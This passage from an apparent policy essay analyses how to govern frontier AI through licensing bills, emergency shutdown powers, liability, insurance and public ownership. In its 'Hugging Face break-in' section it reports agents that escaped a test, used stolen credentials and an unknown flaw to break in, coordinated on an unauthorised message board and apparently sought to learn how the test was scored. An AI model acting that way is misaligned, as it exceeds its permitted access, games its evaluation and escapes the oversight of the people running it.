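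Of the three main draft bills in Congress, only Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing scheme. Both it and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations for checks, while the SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another proposal, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Senate negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), but their talks had stalled within about two weeks, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan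 AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

| Law or proposal | Status | What officials can see | What they can forbid or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Documents, incident reports and, if they ask, the model | Continued sale of a risky model |
| SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | False statements and breaches of the company's own framework |
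| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Disclosures and incident reports | Breaches of disclosure duties |
| June 2026 executive order | In force, voluntary | Models that developers choose to share | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Frameworks, audits, incident reports | Development, release or internal use, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Models, through evaluators inside the company | Unsafe releases and overly fast growth in capabilities |
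| MONITOR Act | Bill | Findings of independent organisations | Any release without approval |

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes an emergency power in the July bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

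In the biological case, officials want two more months of testing, but a provisional order would expire about two weeks before it ended. To finish the tests, the Secretary would have to make a full finding that the danger was present or impending, which is roughly what the two biologists disagree about. An official who licensed every release could withhold approval until the results came in.

The emergency power does extend to internal control, because it covers training and the company's own use of a model. The bill would also restrain the government by making these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have ruled out the June export order if the government had relied on that ground. A developer could plan around a 45-day suspension more easily than around a letter with no end date.

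Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill together, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to committee on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on the same subjects, but none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws.

### Anthropic's proposal

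In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models, comparing them with cars, aircraft and drugs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that a release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release.

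The framework that Anthropic published with the essay is more tentative about blocking models than about testing or disclosure. It lists options for giving an agency power over unsafe models and says governments could begin with a lighter version. The agency could act if the developer hadn't published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if either the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

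Under the framework, a developer that had met its duties could release a model without asking permission, and the agency could intervene only after finding a violation. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, the newsletter *Out of Control*, which is critical of the plan, describes Anthropic's goal as pre-release licensing in the style of the Food and Drug Administration, which would be stricter.

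Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent overreach, which determine who holds residual control. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. If an evaluator concluded that the model with the ambiguous test results was safe enough, officials who disagreed could question the evaluator's independence or access, but they couldn't substitute their own judgement. A private organisation, usually one the developer had hired, would make the final decision on the doubtful case. Another option would make the agency go to court for every remedy, with temporary restrictions in the meantime if the danger was imminent. That would give officials more room to judge the risk, but they would still have to prove their case.

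### What delay costs

Critics of licensing often object first to the delay it causes. In the numerical example, a second and third test raise the average net benefit from $3.6 billion to $7.8 billion. They are worth running unless the delay reduces the $10 billion benefit of each approved model by more than about $4.6 billion. A delay of a few weeks would hardly reduce it that much, but a year might, because rival models catch up quickly.

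Officials also have reason to be slower than the public would like. People blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, but few notice when a useful model arrives late. Suppose an official fears blame enough to count harm at twice its real cost. The highest risk she will accept falls from 1% to 0.5%, so she refuses a model with a remaining risk of 0.6%, and the public loses the whole $3.6 billion. A statutory deadline would help, but it would make an overworked office lenient if missing it meant automatic approval, and strict if missing it meant automatic refusal.

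The shortage of experts makes delay worse. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the law can oversee frontier AI without a huge increase in the state's capacity, because so few firms build it. But he notes that developers update their models almost weekly. Requiring a licence for each change would overwhelm any agency, while licensing only major models would miss changes that add up. Ball proposes overseeing the company, including its research and internal procedures, rather than each model. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) includes a similar suggestion, that regulators assess each company's most capable models every quarter. Either approach would require less expertise but bring the regulator closer to running the company.

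### Whom licensing protects

A licence can shelter established developers from competition. Suppose an application costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and staff time. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies. The July FRONTIER text would require continuous outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic proposes covering developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending that also train models using more than 10²⁵ operations.

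Exemptions protect competition but carry some risk, because a small developer can also build a dangerous model. They may also come to cover more capable models as algorithms improve. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2 × 10²⁵ next year, well below the July bill's threshold. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to legislate again to cover such a model.

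The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry resisted an earlier federal draft that required audits by licensed private organisations. This is only weak evidence against the view that licensing simply benefits large developers, because a company can dislike an audit and still benefit if the audit keeps rivals out.

Regulatory capture is a more persistent danger. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire the regulation they want, because a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than a public whose members each have little to lose. Suppose a weaker testing standard would save each of five developers $200 million but expose 300 million people to an average of $10 each in expected harm. The public would lose $3 billion, and the developers would gain $1 billion. Each developer could still sensibly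 spend millions lobbying for the weaker standard, while almost nobody would spend an afternoon opposing it to avoid a $10 loss.

Developers can influence an agency without bribing anyone, because the agency learns what is technically feasible mainly from them and its staff may hope to work for them. Licensing raises the stakes because a single approval can be worth billions of dollars. Publishing the reasons for each decision makes favours easier to spot, and a waiting period before officials can join a developer makes a future job there less tempting. Anthropic suggests similar waiting periods for outside evaluators, and a common industry fund to pay them. Both proposals are sensible, although Anthropic is one of the companies the evaluators would judge.

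### Depending on the licence holder

A threat to withdraw a licence works only if the developer believes it. Suppose suspending a model would spare the public $5 billion of expected harm but disrupt government services worth $8 billion. Officials will not withdraw the licence, and a developer that knows this can neglect the licence's conditions.

The US government's two actions against Anthropic in 2026 suggest that a government can act against a supplier it depends on. Dependence still seems to affect the terms, since the Department of War insisted on keeping Claude for up to six more months.

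A developer is more likely to believe that the state will impose a smaller penalty. For example, a ban on releasing the next model, which Anthropic has suggested as a remedy, would cost the developer future sales without interrupting the services the state already uses. Fines alone may be too small. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days would owe up to $450 million for a single violation, less than a twentieth of the $10 billion benefit in the licensing example. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which puts managers at personal risk. The state can also strengthen its position by keeping a second supplier ready, so that withdrawal would harm it less.

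### Licensed private regulators

Some proposals would have government-licensed private organisations do much of the checking. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those outcomes. Ball's scheme would instead let developers choose whether to be overseen by a private body, which would check whether they met a heightened standard of care. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

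Both proposals try to address the shortage of expertise by using private organisations, which can pay more than public agencies and change their methods faster. Ball would let the government authorise several of these organisations so that different approaches could compete.

Certifiers may compete to be lenient. If a developer can apply to three certifiers with independent tests and use whichever approves the model, the risk after approval rises from 0.6% to 1.4%, just as it does when the developer reports the best of three tests. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that a government agency rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. Random assignment would bring the risk back to 0.6%, but it would also remove much of the competition that Ball wants, as do Hadfield and Clark. Ball's proposal includes safeguards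 against a race to the bottom.

Under the July FRONTIER text, a certifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives a certifier a good reason to record its doubts. But disasters are too rare to show which certifiers are lenient. A certifier that approved ten models a year, each with a 0.6% risk of being dangerous, would approve a dangerous one about every 17 years on average. A certifier that accepted a 1.4% risk would do so about every 7 years. Both would probably have clean records for several years.

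The government therefore has to judge certifiers by their methods, and the bill would make each applicant submit its tests, measures and staff qualifications for approval. That requires officials who understand the tests, so private regulators reduce the state's need for expertise but don't remove it. If the government approved a lax certifier under Ball's scheme, developers approved by that certifier would also gain protection from some of the lawsuits that might otherwise have made them careful.

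## Liability and insurance for harm already done

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent it, whether or not a rule specifies how. It can act on everything it knows about its models, including things officials may never learn. But the threat of a lawsuit works only if victims can identify the developer, prove their case and collect the money.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation is the better choice. Liability has the advantage when firms know more about the risk than officials do, and regulation when firms couldn't pay in full for the harm or might never be sued. Liability also usually costs less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to visit careful firms as well as careless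 ones.

For frontier AI these considerations conflict. Developers know their models better than anyone, but the worst accidents could cost more than they own and be hard to trace. Administrative cost probably matters least, because there are few frontier developers and inspecting them all would cost little compared with the harm at stake.

### Shavell's model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the first three considerations into a calculation. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident causes harm h. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

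x + p(x)h.

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}.

Here q is the chance that victims sue, and y is the firm's assets. The formula uses min{h, y}, the smaller of h and y, because a firm can't lose more than it has. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two expressions are identical and the firm takes the right amount of care; otherwise it takes too little.

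A regulator can order firms to take more care, but it can't see how much harm each one might do. It knows only the range across all firms, so it sets a single standard that suits the average firm. As a result, safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little.

A firm that faces both a safety standard and liability spends what the standard requires or what the threat of a suit makes worthwhile, whichever is more. The more dangerous firms go beyond the standard because they have more to lose in court. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard, which spares the safer firms some wasted expense. Using both instruments is often best for this reason, but regulation alone does just as well where liability is so weak that no firm would exceed the standard. This reasoning assumes that firms can still be sued after they have met the standard, and Ball's proposal for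 private certifiers would partly remove that possibility.

Shavell illustrates the model with firms whose accidents would each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every thousand-dollar amount equally likely. If a firm spends x dollars on care, the probability of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each extra dollar cuts it by about a tenth. Ideal spending for a firm whose accident would cause h dollars of harm is 10 ln(0.1h), which is $69.08 for the least dangerous firm and $92.10 for the most dangerous. The regulator uses the average harm of $55,000 and so requires spending of 10 ln(5,500), or $86.12.

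The table compares the average cost per firm, including care and expected harm, for three combinations of assets and chance of being sued. The ideal average would be $94.66.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard of $86.12 alone | Both together | Best standard when used with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.77 | $96.12 | $94.77 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.21 | $96.12 | $96.07 | $76 |
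| $60,000 and 50% | $99.46 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $86.12 |

In the top row, liability determines how much care nearly all firms take, and the standard affects only a few of the safest. In the bottom row, liability adds nothing. Shavell says liability beats regulation in the middle row, but his formula gives almost equal results, with the standard better by a few cents.

Under the same formula, a firm facing only liability has an accident probability h/(q·min{h, y}) times the ideal one, where h is the harm, y is the firm's assets and q is the chance of a suit. If the harm is ten times the firm's assets and there is an even chance of a suit, an accident is 10/0.5, or 20, times as likely as the ideal. In the example, such a firm saves about $30 on care. A different p(x) would give a different multiplier, but the firm would still take too little care.

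Shavell also considers a case in which the regulator knows about a danger that firms can only guess at. In his example, firms have assets of $80,000, face a 90% chance of suit, and expect the danger to add $10,000 to the harm. If it actually adds $20,000, the best standard to use alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. If it adds nothing, no standard is needed. Governments may have such knowledge about AI. An intelligence agency might know which hostile groups are trying to misuse a model, and a developer that doesn't know this will underestimate the harm it could be liable for.

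### What developers could pay

A firm that can't pay in full for the harm it may cause is judgment-proof. Trout (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025) asked whether frontier developers would be judgment-proof if a court ordered them to pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would not be, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims about children's safety on Facebook and Instagram (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

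Trout thought many of the start-ups could plausibly go bankrupt. Much of their value lies in algorithms and staff, and employees can leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. He couldn't tell what would happen to OpenAI, whose investors might put in more money after such a judgment or rush to sell.

These estimates date from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion, more than the whole sum in his test, at a valuation of $380 billion. But victims can't collect from a valuation. It would fall after a disaster, when they needed the money, and shareholders don't have to put in more.

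Trout concludes that developers' inability to pay large damages isn't the industry's main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He worries more about the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and safety research that each developer neglects because its rivals would share the benefit. He works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has an interest in the view that insurance can help with these problems. His guess also raises doubts about liability in general, because a chief executive who would ignore a $20 billion reserve might also give little thought to the prospect of a $20 billion judgment.

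A developer's ability to pay matters much more if the harm exceeds $20 billion. The table applies the multiplier from Shavell's example to three hypothetical developers, assuming a 50% chance of a lawsuit.

| Assets that victims could reach | Multiplier for $20 billion of harm | Multiplier for $1 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 8 | 400 |
| $30 billion | 2 | 67 |
| $300 billion | 2 | 6.7 |

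If the harm is $20 billion, the two richer developers behave alike, because both could pay for it and only the chance of not being sued makes them less careful. If the harm is $1 trillion, even the richest developer takes far too much risk. Liability can therefore discourage ordinary accidents at the largest companies fairly well, but it does much less to discourage a catastrophe at any of them.

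### Tracing harm to a model

The chance of a successful suit, q, depends largely on proof. Shavell's example is lung cancer, which might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Health and environmental harms also tend to appear years later, or to be spread across so many people that no single victim finds it worth suing.

Some harm from AI will be easy to trace. An agent that breaks into a server leaves logs, and its developer may announce the incident. An attack by people who had consulted several companies' models and a few textbooks would be much harder to trace.

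If such groups succeed 4% of the time without a particular model and 6% of the time with it, about a third of those that succeeded with the model would have failed without it. American civil courts normally require proof that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. None of the attacks meets that standard, so the developer pays nothing, even though it is responsible for about a third of them. If the model had raised the success rate to 10%, every attack would meet the standard, and the developer could have to pay for all of them.

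In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell describes a standard correction for harm that often goes unpunished. If a firm has to pay only with probability q, courts can multiply damages by 1/q, so a firm with an even chance of escaping liability would pay double when caught. This works for a $5 billion accident at a company worth $300 billion, but not for a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the company couldn't pay even the original damages.

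### Damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a solution to this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under his proposal, if a developer caused a modest accident through conduct that could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe it risked. The developer would then pay while it still had the money.

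A developer with $30 billion in assets could carelessly create a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $3 million because it can lose no more than its assets. The public bears the other $97 million. If the same carelessness also creates a 1% chance of a $10 million accident, a court could add $9.7 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer's expected payment would then rise by 1% of $9.7 billion, which equals the $97 million it would otherwise not expect to pay.

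An award of that kind would be 970 times the actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, so Weil's scheme might need a different legal form. The court would also have to estimate the odds of a disaster that didn't happen, which is harder than the question about the ambiguous test on which the two biologists disagreed. And if no smaller accident came before a catastrophe, there would never be an award. The scheme is still a good idea for risks that cause smaller accidents first, because it would make developers pay heavily for those accidents.

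### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to insure themselves in full, so that someone can always pay for the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this can make firms either more careful or less careful, depending on what the insurer can observe.

A precaution that costs $250 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5% is worth taking, because it reduces the expected harm by $500 million. But an uninsured developer with $30 billion in assets would skip it. The developer can't pay more than it has, so the precaution would reduce its expected payment by only $150 million.

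If the developer has to buy full cover and the insurer can check whether it took the precaution, taking it cuts the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer does. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way and the developer has no financial reason to take the precaution. It would skip even a $100 million version, which it would have bought when its own $30 billion was at risk. In this case compulsory insurance compensates the victims but makes the accident more likely.

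These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell finds that judgment-proofness is less of a problem under negligence, because a firm can avoid liability altogether by taking enough care. If courts regarded the $250 million precaution as necessary, an uninsured developer would take it and owe nothing rather than skip it and expect to pay $300 million.

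Under negligence, the court has to know what adequate care is and whether the firm took it. Shavell points out that negligence also does little to limit how often a firm does something dangerous. A developer that tested every model adequately would pay nothing for the remaining risk, whether it trained two models a year or twenty. He adds that courts would also find it hard to include research and development in a standard of care.

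According to Trout, insurers can check on and influence a developer through deductibles, premiums based on each customer's risk, audits, and refusing cover to companies that fall short. But an insurer would face the same difficulties inside a lab as a regulator. METR's reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment, and an insurer relying on the same evidence could hardly price that risk well.

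The insurance market isn't filling the gap by itself. According to Trout, ordinary policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap payouts per claim, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) found that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk more broadly. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the US government to help build a stronger insurance market, mainly so that more businesses will adopt AI.

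Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders, in the filing for its stock market listing, that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Trout would make the major developers buy catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own together. A single insurer wouldn't have to cut its safety requirements to win customers, and it could pay for safety research without competitors sharing the benefit. He would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owns, since the developer would still bear the risk.

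### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power in the United States already combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must carry about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

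The shared layer gives nuclear operators a reason to monitor one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up a body to inspect each other's plants. A similar pool for frontier AI would have far fewer members. With five developers, each would bear a fifth of the shared cost, compared with about a hundredth for a single reactor, so each would have a stronger reason to monitor the others. But a disaster at one might also drive away the other four's customers and investors, leaving them less able to contribute.

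The limit on liability has the opposite effect. In Shavell's formula, the limit replaces y whenever it is lower than the firm's assets. A developer with $300 billion, certain to face a suit over $1 trillion of harm, has a multiplier of about 3.3. With a $16 billion limit, the multiplier is 62.5. So the nuclear arrangement might make a small start-up more careful, by forcing it to insure, but make a rich developer less careful.

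Unlimited liability doesn't guarantee payment. Japanese law put no limit on what the Tokyo Electric Power Company owed after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the company could not pay, and in 2012 a state-backed fund took a majority of its voting shares. The government later estimated the total cost, including dismantling the plant, at about ¥21.5 trillion, then roughly $190 billion. Taxpayers and electricity customers ended up supporting the company.

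### The Hugging Face break-in

The first large test of liability for a loss of control over AI agents is now in a California court. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

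Fifteen state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards while assuring the public that it had them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He says the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. He accuses the company of ignoring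 obvious signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that company officials told his office of more than 80 losses of control during testing, but then refused to give details and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It said that since the break-in it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts his account. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

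Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. He wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from risky practices and repay money that others lost. He also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend far more on how the court counted violations than on the rate. Counting each of 80 incidents once would produce a penalty of $200,000 against one defendant, while counting ten million people who had each received a misleading assurance would produce one of $25 billion.

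Causation is often the hardest thing to prove in a case about AI, but it should be easier here because OpenAI has acknowledged what its agents did. The case also shows why a state might sue even if the direct victim doesn't. As Shavell explains, a victim weighs its own losses against its legal costs and ignores the accidents that a suit would prevent elsewhere. A company might sensibly decide not to sue after a break-in that did limited damage, even though the public would gain a lot from a suit.

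The orders Bonta wants would be close to regulation. A judge would decide what safeguards OpenAI must use before its next test, and someone would have to check that it used them. The orders would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would presumably take note.

### The chatbot suits

The other state cases concern ChatGPT's conversations with the public. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, claiming product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The attorney general named both the OpenAI Foundation and the business as defendants. Adding defendants is one of the remedies Shavell discusses for judgment-proofness, because it puts more people's assets at stake, including people who can control what the company does.

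Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. Levy reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI says it already has protections for children, including safeguards against self-harm content and reminders to take a break. It also says it wants industry-wide policies.

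The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to limit OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand has little to do with the alleged injuries. It would use a consumer protection case to impose a licence condition, and a state judge would decide what counts as proof of alignment.

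### Suing a state-owned lab

If the federal government owned OpenAI, most of these cases would be very different, because under sovereign immunity nobody may sue a government without its consent. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people seek compensation for federal employees' negligence much as they could from a private employer.

The Federal Tort Claims Act has an exception for discretionary functions. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that the exception covers an official who had a real choice to make and whose choice involved weighing public policy. It doesn't cover an official who broke a specific binding rule.

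The exception can apply to large disasters. In 1947 fertiliser made under a federal programme exploded aboard a ship at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) that the victims couldn't recover damages, because the officials who planned how to make and ship the fertiliser had been exercising discretion. In 1955 Congress passed a special law to compensate them.

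Releasing the model with the ambiguous biological test would probably count as discretionary too, since officials would be weighing a disputed danger against the benefits of release. A decision to test agents with their safeguards off to learn what they can do might also count. But the exception wouldn't apply if a technician connected a test to the internet in breach of a binding federal rule. A state-owned lab with few binding safety rules would therefore be harder to sue than one with many, which gives managers a reason to keep their procedures vague.

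Other limits in the act would rule out much of what the states are asking for. It doesn't allow punitive damages, claims for deceit or misrepresentation, or claims that arise in a foreign country, and courts have held that it doesn't permit strict liability. Weil's scheme for near misses would be unavailable. A state generally can't regulate or fine a federal operation unless Congress clearly agrees, so Bonta would have no case like his present one.

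Congress could allow people to sue a state-owned lab, as it did when it created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), a case about a boating accident involving a fallen power line, the Supreme Court held that the discretionary function exception does not protect the authority. When it does commercial work such as supplying electricity, it is liable as a private company would be. A lab set up this way could face suits over a chatbot it sold to the public, but might still have some immunity for work that only governments do, such as intelligence or defence.

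Even a successful suit would do less to make the lab careful. The Treasury pays most judgments against federal agencies from a permanent fund, not from the agency's budget. In Shavell's terms, y becomes enormous for the victims, who can be sure of payment, but close to zero for the managers who decide how much care to take. A manager who skipped the $250 million precaution could spend the money on something else, and the Treasury would face the $100 billion claim. Congress could charge judgments to the lab's budget, but it would probably make up the loss if it wanted the lab to continue, as with the soft budget constraint in Schmidt's model.

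The taxpayers funding the compensation would include the victims. If a disaster hurt everyone in the country equally, taxpayers would be compensating themselves, minus the cost of the legal process. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar a victim receives, so direct public relief would be cheaper.

Public ownership therefore weakens deterrence most for accidents that a private developer could have paid for. Fear of a $5 billion judgment might make Alphabet's shareholders insist on more testing, while the head of a state-owned lab would face only political embarrassment. The difference is smaller for a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the private developer would go bankrupt well before covering the damages and the government would probably have to step in, as it did in Japan.

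A private developer can also gain some of the government's immunity by working for it. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a military supplier from a design-defect claim. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned officials of dangers that it knew about but they did not. If the Department of War specified how a model should behave in combat and the developer complied, people harmed by that behaviour might be unable to recover damages from either.

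## Whether a government can police a lab it owns

If private victims and state attorneys general can do little to a state-owned lab in court, keeping it safe falls mainly to other officials. Those officials may work for a body separate from the owner, as when a city owns a power plant and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces pollution law against it. Or they may work for the owner itself, as when a single body owns a plant, is responsible for its output and decides whether it is safe enough to run.

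In their 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson and his co-author Patricia Rachal were pessimistic about regulating a government agency, even when the regulator was a separate agency. They observed that agencies have allies in legislatures, courts and interest groups, and can often get an exemption easily. They concluded that "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible," so people who want more regulation might do better to leave day-to-day management in private hands. If they were right, a government that nationalised an AI lab to make it safer would gain an owner's powers but find the lab harder to regulate.

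### Why a public manager might break a rule

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) turned this argument into a testable theory. They assume that an organisation obeys a rule if obeying costs less than it expects to lose by breaking it. The equipment and staff needed to comply cost a public agency and a private firm the same. But a firm can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while the head of an agency has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or prices, or to cut something else.

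A public agency also risks less than a private firm when it breaks the rule. Regulators are less likely to penalise it, and it is more likely to win an appeal to a court or legislature. It has no shareholders who might sell when the violation becomes public. A fine on a public body takes money from the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close a body that provides an essential service, as Konisky and Teodoro point out about the EPA and the US Navy.

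Suppose a rule requires AI labs to run a $20 million safety test, and a private developer that skips it has a 30% chance of a $100 million fine. The developer runs the test because its expected loss from skipping is $30 million. The head of a state-owned lab has to ask the legislature for the money, and dislikes asking as much as spending another $5 million. If the regulator is also a fifth less likely to fine a public lab, the expected fine is $24 million, less than the $25 million burden of complying, so the lab skips the test. If the treasury then reimbursed 80% of any fine, the expected loss would fall to $4.8 million, and the lab would skip even a $5 million test.

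The regulator makes a similar calculation. Suppose an official regards an unpunished violation as a $10 million loss to the public, and bringing a case costs her office $4 million in staff time and ill will. If politicians or judges have a 20% chance of overturning the penalty, the case is worth $8 million to her on average, so she brings it. If the chance is 70%, the case is worth only $3 million and she doesn't. An agency with powerful allies may therefore escape punishment even if they never intervene.

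### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on EPA records from two laws that regulate public and private organisations doing much the same work. Under the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, they followed 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Each utility served at least 10,000 people, and 89% of the utilities were public.

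They compared public and private facilities, holding constant the type of facility, its size, its recent violations and the regulator's recent action against it. They also controlled for state, year, and local income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up. These controls matter because a public hospital may serve a poorer area, which could affect its compliance regardless of ownership.

| Type of violation | Average for all facilities | Difference under public ownership | Difference relative to the average |
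|---|---|---|---|
| Air: out of compliance during the year | Just over 11% | About 1 percentage point more | 9% |
| Air: high-priority violator | Just over 5% | About 1 percentage point more | 20% |
| Water: health violations per year | 0.15 | 0.02 more | 14% |
| Water: monitoring violations per year | 0.69 | 0.18 more | 29% |

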